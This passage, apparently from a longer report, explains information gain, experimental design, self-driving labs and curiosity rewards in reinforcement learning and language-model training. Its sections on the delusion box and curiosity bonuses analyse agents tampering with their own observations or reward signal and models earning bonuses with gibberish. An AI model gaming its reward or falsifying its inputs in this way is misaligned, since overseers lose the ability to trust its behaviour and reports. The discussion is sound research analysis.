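| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the model knew the person | Information gain |
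|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the last question is almost as hard to predict as the answer to the fourth. But it would be just as hard for the model to predict given the person's identity, so it reveals almost nothing about him. An agent that looked only for unpredictable outcomes could waste many questions this way, and some curiosity rewards have the same weakness.

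### Why scoring takes so much computation

Scoring a yes-or-no question is fairly easy because there are only two outcomes to consider. It is much harder if the outcome could be any number, such as a temperature. The agent then has to simulate outcomes and take the average of

log₂ P(y | θ, d) − log₂ P(y | d)

The second probability is itself an average over all possible values of θ, and the agent needs a new one for each simulated outcome. With 1,000 simulated outcomes and 1,000 values of θ for each, scoring one design takes a million calculations. The agent has to score every candidate design this way, and score them again after every experiment.

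Adding computation also improves the result only slowly. According to Rainforth and colleagues, for most problems the basic method's squared error shrinks no faster than the total computation to the power of −2/3. Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes at least 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

The estimates are also biased. Suppose the true value of P(y | d) is 0.2, and the inner average is equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.3. Its mean is correct, but the mean of its logarithm is too low, so the agent overestimates the information gain by an average of 0.21 bits. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods that remove the bias or restore the usual rate of improvement, but *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still describes the nested estimates as biased and noisy.

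### Planning more than one step ahead

Choosing the best next experiment each time doesn't always produce the best series of experiments. Consider again the lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the agent can make two observations. It can look at either switch, or at the lamp through a dirty window, which provides 0.1 bits per look about whether the lamp is on. Either switch alone provides no information about the lamp, so an agent that considers only its next step will look through the window both times and get at most 0.2 bits. An agent that plans ahead will look at both switches and get the full 1 bit.

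How far ahead an agent looks can affect whether it seeks access to the world. Installing a sensor or getting permission to use a laboratory may provide no information about the agent's problem until the agent makes its first measurement. An agent that scored only the information from its next action would then have no reason to do either.

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives a less obvious example. An agent has two measurements to find a source on a line. The source is most likely near the middle, and its signal weakens with distance. The best single measurement is in the middle, but it can't show which side the source is on, so the agent has to guess where to measure next. The paper's method instead measured first slightly left of the middle and then further to the right, which provided more information in total.

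Before the experiment begins, one method trains a neural network as a *policy*, a rule that turns past results into the next design. It simulates many complete experiments and adjusts the network to increase the total information gain. During the real experiment, the network can then give each new design immediately.

In one test, the network had 30 measurements to find two hidden sources on a flat surface. It learned to search in a spiral and then take several measurements close together wherever it found a strong signal. It chose where to take all 30 measurements in about 0.05 seconds, while a conventional method that planned one step at a time took about two and a half hours. The network also gained at least 20% more information. Foster and colleagues suggest that it did better partly because it planned ahead and partly because it avoided errors the conventional method makes when it updates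 its estimates.

The benefit was much smaller in a simulated epidemic, where the agent chose when to make four counts of infections. The network's choices yielded only about 4% more information than a schedule fixed in advance. Training the network also takes computation, so the approach is most useful when an agent will run the same kind of experiment many times or needs to choose quickly.

Learned policies have since become the main approach in the literature, according to *TestBED* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for comparing design methods. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also trains its policy on the total gain, so the policy accounts for how each choice affects later ones.

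### Does better planning increase the demand for experiments?

Two things are *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Compute and experiments are often complements, because an agent can use compute to choose better experiments. An agent that plans its first weighing gets 1.58 bits from it, while one that just compares two coins gets 0.82. But planning the weighing is useful only if the agent has a balance.

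Suppose an agent uses a balance to find fake coins. It has an unlimited supply of bags, each with twelve coins and one fake, and earns $21 for each fake it identifies. If it plans well, it needs three weighings per bag, so each weighing is worth $7. If it compares coins in pairs and needs seven weighings, each is worth $3. The agent should therefore be willing to pay more for time on the balance if it plans well.

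But an agent with only one bag would buy fewer weighings if it planned well, since it would need three instead of up to seven. As with the reservoir, the effect of better planning depends on whether the agent has a use for more results.

### Paying only for bits that change the choice

Information gain weights every bit equally, but an experiment that yields less information can be worth more to an agent with a goal, as the two surveys of the mining site showed. The coins are a more extreme example.

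Suppose an agent only needs one genuine coin, to pay for a bus ride. A ride is worth 1 and being turned away is worth 0. Any coin it picks has an 11/12 chance of being genuine. If it first weighs one coin against another, it can always find a genuine coin: if the two balance, both are genuine, and if they don't, the other ten are. This weighing provides 0.82 bits and is worth 1/12.

Weighing six coins against six provides 1 bit but is worth nothing to this agent. If the left side is heavier, the agent learns that the fake is either a heavy coin on the left or a light one on the right. All twelve coins are still equally likely to be the fake, so the agent is no better at choosing a genuine coin for the bus. Weighing four against four provides almost twice as much information as weighing one against one, but is worth the same to the agent because both guarantee it a genuine coin.

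The agent can avoid the worst of this by choosing θ more carefully. Rainforth and colleagues point out that θ can be almost any quantity of interest, such as a future prediction. If θ is which coin is fake, regardless of whether it is heavy or light, weighing six coins against six scores zero, as it should. But weighing four against four still scores higher than one against one (0.92 bits versus 0.65), although the agent has no use for the extra information.

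A more complete solution scores each experiment by the expected utility of what the agent will do afterwards, minus the cost of the experiment. The design loop stays the same, and *TestBED* lets users replace information gain with any such utility. Information gain is still a sensible choice for an agent that doesn't know what decisions it will face, or that is collecting data for others to use.

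### When the true answer isn't on the list

All of these scores depend on the agent's model of the world. If the truth isn't among its hypotheses, the agent can follow the best plan and still become certain of something false.

Suppose two of the twelve coins, 1 and 5, are fakes that are too heavy by the same amount, but the agent believes there is only one fake. It weighs 1–4 against 5–8, and they balance. It wrongly concludes that all eight coins are genuine and weighs 9, 10 and 11 against 1, 2 and 3. The right side is heavier because of coin 1, so the agent concludes that 9, 10 or 11 is light. It weighs 9 against 10, and they balance. The agent concludes that coin 11 is a light fake, which reduces its uncertainty from 4.58 bits to zero even though the coin is genuine.

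A false model can also lead the agent to choose experiments that never reveal the mistake. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data. Measurements that are far apart show the slope most accurately, so an agent that maximises information gain always measures at the two ends of the range.

For example, a farmer might believe that each extra kilogram of fertiliser changes the harvest by the same amount. She can use between 0 and 10 kg, so she tests 0 and 10 repeatedly. If d kilograms increase the harvest by d × (10 − d) sacks, she will find no increase at either end and become more and more confident that fertiliser does nothing. Testing 5 kg would have shown an increase of 25 sacks. Her scores don't favour that test because they measure only her uncertainty about which straight line is right, and she hasn't considered that the relationship might be a curve.

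Such an agent should sometimes run experiments that its model rates poorly, to check the model. Rainforth and colleagues report that few practical methods exist for dealing with the problem, and that rules of thumb can work better when the agent can't build an accurate model.

### Measured savings

Choudhury and colleagues tested whether calculating information gain helps language models ask better questions. They used six models from 2024 and three sets of 100 targets. On average, the calculation increased the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask an informative question. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had the right answer by the end of the game.

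| How the program chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asked a question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasoned in words before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picked the best of several candidates by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The program picked the question that split the list most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| The program calculated information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
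| The program calculated information gain but didn't check its list against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Each of these methods had 20 questions, so the best one used extra computation to get more information from the same number of observations. This gain depends on accurate beliefs. In the last row, where the list included names that earlier answers had ruled out, the calculation did worse on animals and things than no calculation.

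These results come from a game in which another language model gave the answers, and newer models may ask better questions without help. The benefit was also smaller when the models had to learn a simulated user's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are much less clear-cut.

Researchers have also measured the savings in *self-driving laboratories*, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The usual measure is the *acceleration factor*:

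acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs / experiments the software needs

Both have to reach the same result. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 of these factors from published studies of materials and chemistry. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher when the software had more variables to adjust.

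Most of these laboratories search for the best recipe, so many score an experiment by its expected improvement over the best result so far. This score is closer to decision value than to information gain. The factors therefore show how much careful selection in general can save, but don't test Lindley's rule in particular.

The typical saving in real research is probably less than sixfold. Most of the studies compared the software with random choices or a regular grid, which experienced chemists usually outperform. Only 7 of the 33 factors came from new physical experiments, and the rest came from simulations or from replaying old data.

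The speedup also depends on the target. In one search for tough structures, the software was 18 times faster at matching the best result from the grid, but 56 times faster at matching the best result the software found.

Adesiji and colleagues also describe a study that compared software with 50 expert chemists at increasing the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they already knew a lot of chemistry. On average, the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a simpler problem with only temperature to adjust, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten.

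Self-driving laboratories can save time by working faster and by choosing better experiments. PoLARIS, at North Carolina State University, makes tiny lead-free crystals that emit light. It mixes each recipe in a small moving droplet, measures how brightly the crystals glow, and uses the result to choose the next recipe. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in one 12-hour campaign, or one every six minutes, choosing from billions of possible recipes. The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in May 2026.

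The university contrasts these 12 hours with the years people can take to find a handful of promising materials. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing good recipes and how much came from running experiments quickly. People still chose the ingredients and set the goal.

Adesiji and colleagues found that the software's advantage over random choices was usually greatest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then shrank. An agent that can test almost every recipe will find the best one regardless of the order in which it tests them. Careful selection therefore helps most when an agent can run only a small fraction of the possible experiments.

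## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

An agent can follow Lindley's rule only if it keeps explicit beliefs and can calculate how each experiment would change them. Most trained agents do neither. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Designers who want such an agent to investigate its surroundings can add a *curiosity reward* for novelty, surprise or learning:

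total reward = task reward + curiosity reward

Researchers usually add a curiosity reward because the task reward is *sparse*, meaning that the agent rarely gets any. Until it gets some by chance, it has no sign of which actions to repeat. If a reward requires 20 particular button presses in a row and there are four buttons, an agent that presses at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

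The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches hazardous rooms for keys that open doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that a player acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves that room once every few million.

The simplest curiosity reward depends on how often an agent has visited a place. The agent might get 1/√n for its nth visit, which is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. This works in a small maze, but an agent with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so every count stays near 1. The three main families of curiosity reward replace counting with something that also works for images.

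### Rewarding prediction errors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should learn to predict what it will observe next and receive a reward when it is wrong. Errors tend to be large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the agent learns, so the agent moves on to other places.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out a problem with predicting raw images. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never predict every pixel, so it will keep earning rewards for watching leaves, which don't matter to it. Their solution was to predict only a summary of each image. They trained one network to look at the images before and after an action and work out which action the agent had taken. To do this, the network needs to notice whatever the agent's actions change, but it has no reason to notice leaves. A second network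 then predicts the next summary from the current one and the action:

curiosity reward = (η/2) × |predicted summary − actual summary|²

where η sets the size of the reward.

One experiment tested curiosity rewards in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the game gave a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the shortest route took about 270 steps, an agent without curiosity never found the vest, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. From a room 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of the runs and the agent without curiosity in none, though each method had only three runs.

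"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" describes an agent trained to play Super Mario Bros. with a curiosity reward and no reward from the game. The agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it from seeing anything new. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Because it had never seen the other side, it had never received a curiosity reward that could teach it to cross.

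### Rewarding novelty

Burda and colleagues used a stranger prediction problem, called *random network distillation*. They set up a neural network f with random settings and never changed it. For each image x, f produces a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for that image. Another network, g, learns to reproduce these numbers for the images the agent has seen:

curiosity reward = |g(x) − f(x)|²

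g is accurate for images like those it has practised on and inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates novelty. The table gives average final scores on six games with sparse rewards.

| Game | No curiosity reward | Error in predicting the next observation | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
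| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The method made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. Even the successes took a huge amount of experience, since most of the experiments ran for nearly two billion frames. Collecting that much experience is practical in a simulator, but not for an agent that must run a laboratory test for every observation.

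The agent was also poor at long-term planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones. The curiosity reward for saving the keys was smaller than the immediate reward for using them, so the agent saved them only occasionally, by chance.

### Rewarding information gain

The third family rewards the agent for changing its beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, gave an agent a probability distribution over models θ of how its environment responds to its actions. After each step, the agent updates this distribution and receives

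curiosity reward = η × Σ P_new(θ) log₂ [P_new(θ) / P_old(θ)]

The sum measures how far the beliefs have moved. For the fair coin and the sensor that is right nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits for either reading. Its average over all possible outcomes is the information gain, so this reward is close to Lindley's criterion. But a neural network has too many possible settings for exact updating, so the agent has to approximate.

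In one test of VIME, a car had to escape a valley and got a reward only once it was out. In this and two similar tasks, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, while VIME agents reached it in most cases. Setting η too high made the agents explore at the expense of the task. Pathak and colleagues report that on the Doom maze with the 270-step route, VIME agents found the vest 46.1% of the time on average, compared with 26.0% for the same learning algorithm without VIME. The 100% score for their own method isn't directly comparable, because that method used a different learning algorithm and they took VIME's figures from another paper.

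### Curiosity in training language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, which has brought back the problem of sparse rewards. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) explains that in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program uses fixed rules to check the model's answer against a reference answer. A model that never solves a particular maths problem gets no reward for it, and a model that has settled on one kind of solution may stop trying others.

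*CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising. For an answer o of T tokens to a question q,

B = −(1/T) Σ log P(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)

total reward = r + min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the ordinary reward, α scales the bonus and κ limits it. Without the limit, a model could earn a lot by writing gibberish, which is always surprising. But if a wrong answer has a reward of 0, the limit is also 0, so this bonus can't help with a problem the model has never solved.

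Other methods reward variety. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that rewarding diversity in a model's internal representations encourages exploration. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes an optional bonus of this kind. The method records the model's internal activity while the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and gives a larger bonus to an answer whose average activity points in a direction that few of the other answers share. A second optional bonus draws on Schmidhuber's later idea of rewarding an agent for finding ways to compress its data. Each bonus has a tenth of the main reward's weight.

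These methods use the idea of curiosity but provide little evidence about whether agents will want sensors or laboratories. Solving maths problems is limited by computation, and the only new observation the model gets is the checker's verdict.

### The noisy television

In a thought experiment known as the *noisy-TV problem*, an agent rewarded for surprise may sit forever in front of a television showing random static, because the static is impossible to predict.

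The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, every toss has a surprise of 1 bit, even after a million tosses. But the agent already knows the coin's bias, so no toss can teach it anything about the bias. In the notation of experimental design,

information gain = H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the bias) = 1 − 1 = 0

If the agent doesn't know the coin's bias, tossing it is informative at first. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that if the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, the information gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n tosses. The table applies their approach to one coin.

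| What the agent knows | Average surprise of the next toss | Information gain about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bias | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 50 heads in 100 tosses | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| The coin is exactly fair | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise would value all four tosses equally, while one that seeks information would gradually lose interest.

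Rewards for errors in predicting the next observation fail this test. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with this kind of reward on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. The agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would take it through the door. It scored 400, far less than an agent with no curiosity reward.

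The summaries that Pathak and colleagues used partly protect against distraction by random noise. When static covered 40% of the agent's view, the agent using these summaries still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. But the agent had no influence over that static. If it had a remote control that changed the channel at random, the picture would help the network identify which action the agent had taken, so training would favor including the screen in the summaries.

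Random network distillation avoids the problem for the coin. Its predictor only has to reproduce f's fixed output for a picture of heads or tails, not predict the next toss, and it soon learns both outputs. Static is harder because the screen almost never shows the same picture twice, so the reward fades only if what the predictor learns from old static also works for new static. Pathak and colleagues point out that rewards based on counting visits have the same weakness.

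A reward for information gain isn't vulnerable to random noise in principle, as long as the agent's models allow for randomness. Neither is a reward for *improvement* in prediction, which Schmidhuber also suggested in 1991, because an agent can't get better at predicting random noise. Burda and colleagues say such measures tend to take too much computation to use on a large scale.

### Agents that want only knowledge

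Some theorists have studied agents whose only final goal is to learn, whereas the agents described so far all had, or could have had, a task. Most of this work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and maximises expected reward.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring the world completely. The agent needs no external rewards and prefers the future observations it considers least probable. This is a good way to learn in a world without randomness. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely hypotheses and can open one of two boxes. If all eight predict the same contents for the red box, opening it would teach the agent nothing. If each predicts different contents for the blue box, whatever the agent finds there has a probability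 of 1/8 and provides 3 bits of information by ruling out seven hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise and seeking information are the same when the world has no randomness.

Seeking improbable observations and seeking information lead to different behaviour in a world with random events, such as dice rolls or static. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore designed an agent that maximises expected information gain, and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a small simulated grid with a source of noise next to the starting square. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the one that sought information ignored it.

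### Would a knowledge-seeker fool itself?

An agent that can alter its own sensors might prefer false observations to true ones. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a *delusion box*, a program between the agent and the world that the agent can set to change its observations in any way.

A reward maximiser's reward is one of those observations, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Its average reward would be lower without the box, so it uses the box and stops caring what happens outside. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking accurate predictions would do the same, because the box's output is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from the box, because it wrote the program and already knows what the box will show. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent wouldn't consistently choose the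 box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says that their arguments are not complete proofs.

The data processing inequality supports the conclusion for agents that seek information about the outside world. If the box calculates its output from real observations, the output can contain no more information about the world than the observations do. A box that only turns every picture upside down preserves all of that information, so it does no harm.

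The argument is weaker for an agent that seeks surprise, like Orseau's original one. Suppose its camera can send 1,024 different pictures, and the real view has an average surprise of 3 bits. If the agent could connect the box to some dice and make every picture equally likely, the average surprise would rise to 10 bits, so it would prefer the box. The argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore depends on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. The 2013 agent would have no reason to keep watching the dice once it had learned their probabilities.

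A real agent has limited computing power, so it could also write a pseudorandom generator whose output it couldn't predict in the time available. If it were rewarded for surprise, it could keep earning rewards indefinitely by running the generator. Ring and Orseau modelled their agents closely on AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and could predict the output exactly.

More importantly, the argument doesn't apply to the curious agents that researchers have trained. A VIME agent maximises reward, and its information gain is a number added to that reward. If it could change that number directly, it would have the same reason to do so as any other reward maximiser. An agent is protected only if it judges plans by how much it expects to learn, not by the reward it expects to see. Whether a trained agent would use a delusion box also depends on what it learned to value in training, which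 a proof about idealised maximisers doesn't establish.

### Curiosity and irreversible traps

Learning by trial and error is dangerous if some errors are permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always reach any state from any other. Cohen and colleagues asked what happens without this assumption.

Their theorem is about *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any computable environment, such an agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from its situation at that point. This demand seems modest, because an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help. They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any event the agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or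 become permanently out of reach.

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan a limited number of times, say 50, and then never again, although the chance to try it keeps coming back.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one for the first 50 attempts, but gives maximal rewards forever after the 51st. Nothing in the agent's experience rules this out.
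3. In that environment, the agent would be missing out forever by not trying again, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep trying every plan without end.
4. If one of those plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 attempts.

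So the agent is eventually destroyed unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump to find out.

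The theorem does not establish when the disaster will occur, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment. It concerns the guarantee of asymptotic optimality more than curiosity itself. Orseau and colleagues showed that the 2013 information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which makes sense because a trap would end its learning. But it can avoid a trap only if it has some warning. BayesExp and Inq, two asymptotically optimal agents that explore by maximising information gain, both fell into traps when Cohen and colleagues tested them.

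Researchers have proposed that agents explore more safely by avoiding options with a bad worst case, practising in a simulator, taking only actions they can probably reverse, or asking for help. Each method has a drawback. For example, an agent that takes only reversible actions can't test whether an irreversible one is safe.

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, it is more likely to hand over control for a while. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee hands over control less and less often, and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. In their test, agents moved around a grid of 100 squares, some with rewards and some with traps that imposed a permanent penalty of 30 per step. The mentor knew where the traps were but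 otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent.

Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe when it acts on its own, and a mentor who doesn't understand the dangers wouldn't help much. But Mentee's design shows that an agent may want access to an experienced person more than it wants to run its own experiments.

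### Exploring without a bonus

A curiosity reward makes information a final goal by design. An agent that searches every room because novelty earns points is doing what its designers rewarded, so its success doesn't show that agents with other goals will seek information.

The experiments do support the weaker claim that information is useful for other goals, since curious agents found more vests and scored more points. Agents that received only the task reward would have benefited from the same exploration but mostly failed to do it, so in those games, at least, they didn't discover the usefulness of information by themselves.

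An ideal, or *Bayes-optimal*, agent chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, taking into account what it will learn along the way and how it will use that information. It receives no bonus for learning, so it explores only when doing so is the best way to obtain other rewards.

Cohen and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a machine with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the right lever never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the total is scaled so that receiving 1 at every step is worth 1.

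If the agent always pulls the left lever, it gets 0.5. Suppose it tries the right lever once at the start and goes back to the left if that fails. If the right lever pays, the agent can keep pulling it and get 1, a gain of 0.5. If not, the agent has lost one payment of 1/2, which is worth 0.05 on this scale. The expected benefit is

1/4 × 0.5 − 3/4 × 0.05 = 0.0875

so the agent should explore. This is the value of information again, with the lost payment as the cost of the experiment.

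The agent also uses this calculation to decide when to stop exploring. Suppose it tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will ever give a reward is then 1/103. Even if the agent could be sure of picking the right moment, another try would have an expected value of 1/103 × 0.5 − 102/103 × 0.05, or about −0.045. It therefore never tries the right lever again, although it might be missing a large reward. This means it isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will try everything. It may still fall into a trap to which it assigned a low probability, but it can avoid exploring when the risk outweighs the expected benefit.

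How long such an agent explores depends on its goals and how much it values future rewards. With these rewards, a single try is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 11. If each reward counted 0.999 times as much as the one before, a chance above 1 in 1,001 would be enough.

Working out a Bayes-optimal plan is rarely practical, because the agent has to consider everything it might observe and how it would respond. *computational complexity of rl with traps*, a LessWrong post, notes that Bayes-optimality is still well defined when an environment contains traps, but that its computational complexity is a problem. Designers add curiosity rewards partly because their agents can't do this planning. A more capable agent might need these rewards less, since it could work out for itself which observations would help with its task.

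## Do agents gather information when they are not rewarded for it?

One way to test whether an agent seeks information as a means to something else is to reward it only for its task, penalize each observation, and see whether it still makes observations.

To test whether an agent gathers information as a means to a goal, the information itself should earn no reward, and the agent should have to give something up to get it. An agent with a curiosity bonus may just be collecting the bonus. An agent that gives up nothing by looking may look out of habit, like the AI agents that Zeng and colleagues found rereading unchanged files. An agent that treats information as a means should gather more of it when the question is harder, and less when it has to give up more to get it. It should also do worse if someone else picks its observations at random.

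### Agents trained in simulated worlds

Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) ran an early and unusually clear version of this test in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to identify the heaviest of four simulated blocks, whose masses were chosen randomly and could not be inferred from their appearance. At each step, the agent could either push one block and watch how it moved, or give its answer. It received a positive reward for a right answer, a negative reward for a wrong answer or for not answering within 100 steps, and no reward for pushing.

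Each push took one step, and each step multiplied the final reward by 0.95 in some experiments and 0.99 in others, so four pushes before a right answer reduced the reward by 19% or 4%. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the agent is 80% sure. Its expected reward for answering now is 0.6. At 0.95, another push is worthwhile only if the agent expects it to raise the chance of a right answer above 81.6%. At 0.99, the threshold is 80.3%.

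The agents' behaviour fitted this reasoning. In the easiest version, one block had an average mass of 0.91 and the others 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents trained on it usually answered as soon as they found a heavy block. In the hardest version, the averages were 0.75 and 0.25, and agents usually made at least four pushes, enough to try every block. Agents trained with a smaller penalty for delay also took longer when the two heaviest blocks were close in mass, although the number of steps varied a lot.

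Denil and colleagues then let trained agents decide when to push and when to answer, but applied each push to a random block. The agents took about as long as before but were less accurate at every difficulty level, so their own choice of blocks had been giving them useful information.

In a second task, the agent had to knock down a tower of five blocks, some stuck together, and count the separate pieces. Trained agents were almost always right. The researchers then shortened each step to as little as a tenth of its usual length. An agent that had learned to wait for a fixed number of steps would have answered before the tower fell. The agent they tested took many more steps, and waited about the same simulated time across most of the step lengths tested.

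Delay is a flawed way to discourage looking, however, because it shrinks penalties as well as rewards. An agent that guesses among four blocks is wrong three times in four, so if the penalty is as large as the reward, a guess has an expected value of −0.5 and waiting reduces the expected loss. The first push or two may therefore not have lowered the agent's expected reward. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each push would have avoided this problem, which doesn't affect the comparison with random pushes.

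In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on puzzles about cause and effect. Each puzzle had five variables, one of them hidden, with random causal links between them. For four steps, the agent could set a visible variable to a high value and see what happened to the others. The program then forced one variable to a low value, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now be highest. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. The agent received no reward during the first four steps and was penalized if it tried to answer early.

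Agents that chose their own interventions earned significantly more reward than agents whose interventions were random, on puzzles with causal structures not seen in training. They also did better than agents with only passive data when a hidden variable influenced the variable whose value the program forced, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

But the agents had no other use for those four steps, so they gave up nothing by gathering information. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because an agent generally needs to set each of the four visible variables once to work out the structure, and four random choices cover all four only 9% of the time. An agent could do better by learning to go through the variables in order.

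In both experiments the agent always had the same kind of question to answer. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA on billions of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Each task had its own goal and its own rules, such as one that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into new objects when they come close together. The simulation could hide some or all of the rules from AdA. AdA received a reward only while its goal was satisfied. Each attempt lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world reset but AdA kept its memory.

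On new tasks, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently on later attempts. When it was given more attempts, its final attempt improved on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. A network with a simpler kind of memory adapted poorly, and larger networks with longer memories adapted better, presumably because an agent has to remember the results of its experiments to use them.

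AdA spent time on experiments that it could have spent earning rewards. However, the team didn't vary this tradeoff or compare AdA's experiments with random ones. They inferred from the paths AdA took that it was testing hypotheses. The result is still important for the convergence thesis because the same network learned to experiment in pursuit of a very large number of goals.

In all three cases, over a huge number of attempts, training reinforced observations because they led to reward. This shows that information gathering can develop without a curiosity bonus, but not that an agent would gather information in a situation unlike its training.

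### Language models that settle too early

Language models are often given tasks they were not trained on, and they have to work out from a description whether exploring would help. A common test is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of levers that each give a reward with a different unknown probability. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in a limited number of pulls. It gets no reward for information itself, and each time it tries an unfamiliar lever, it gives up whatever its current favourite would have produced.

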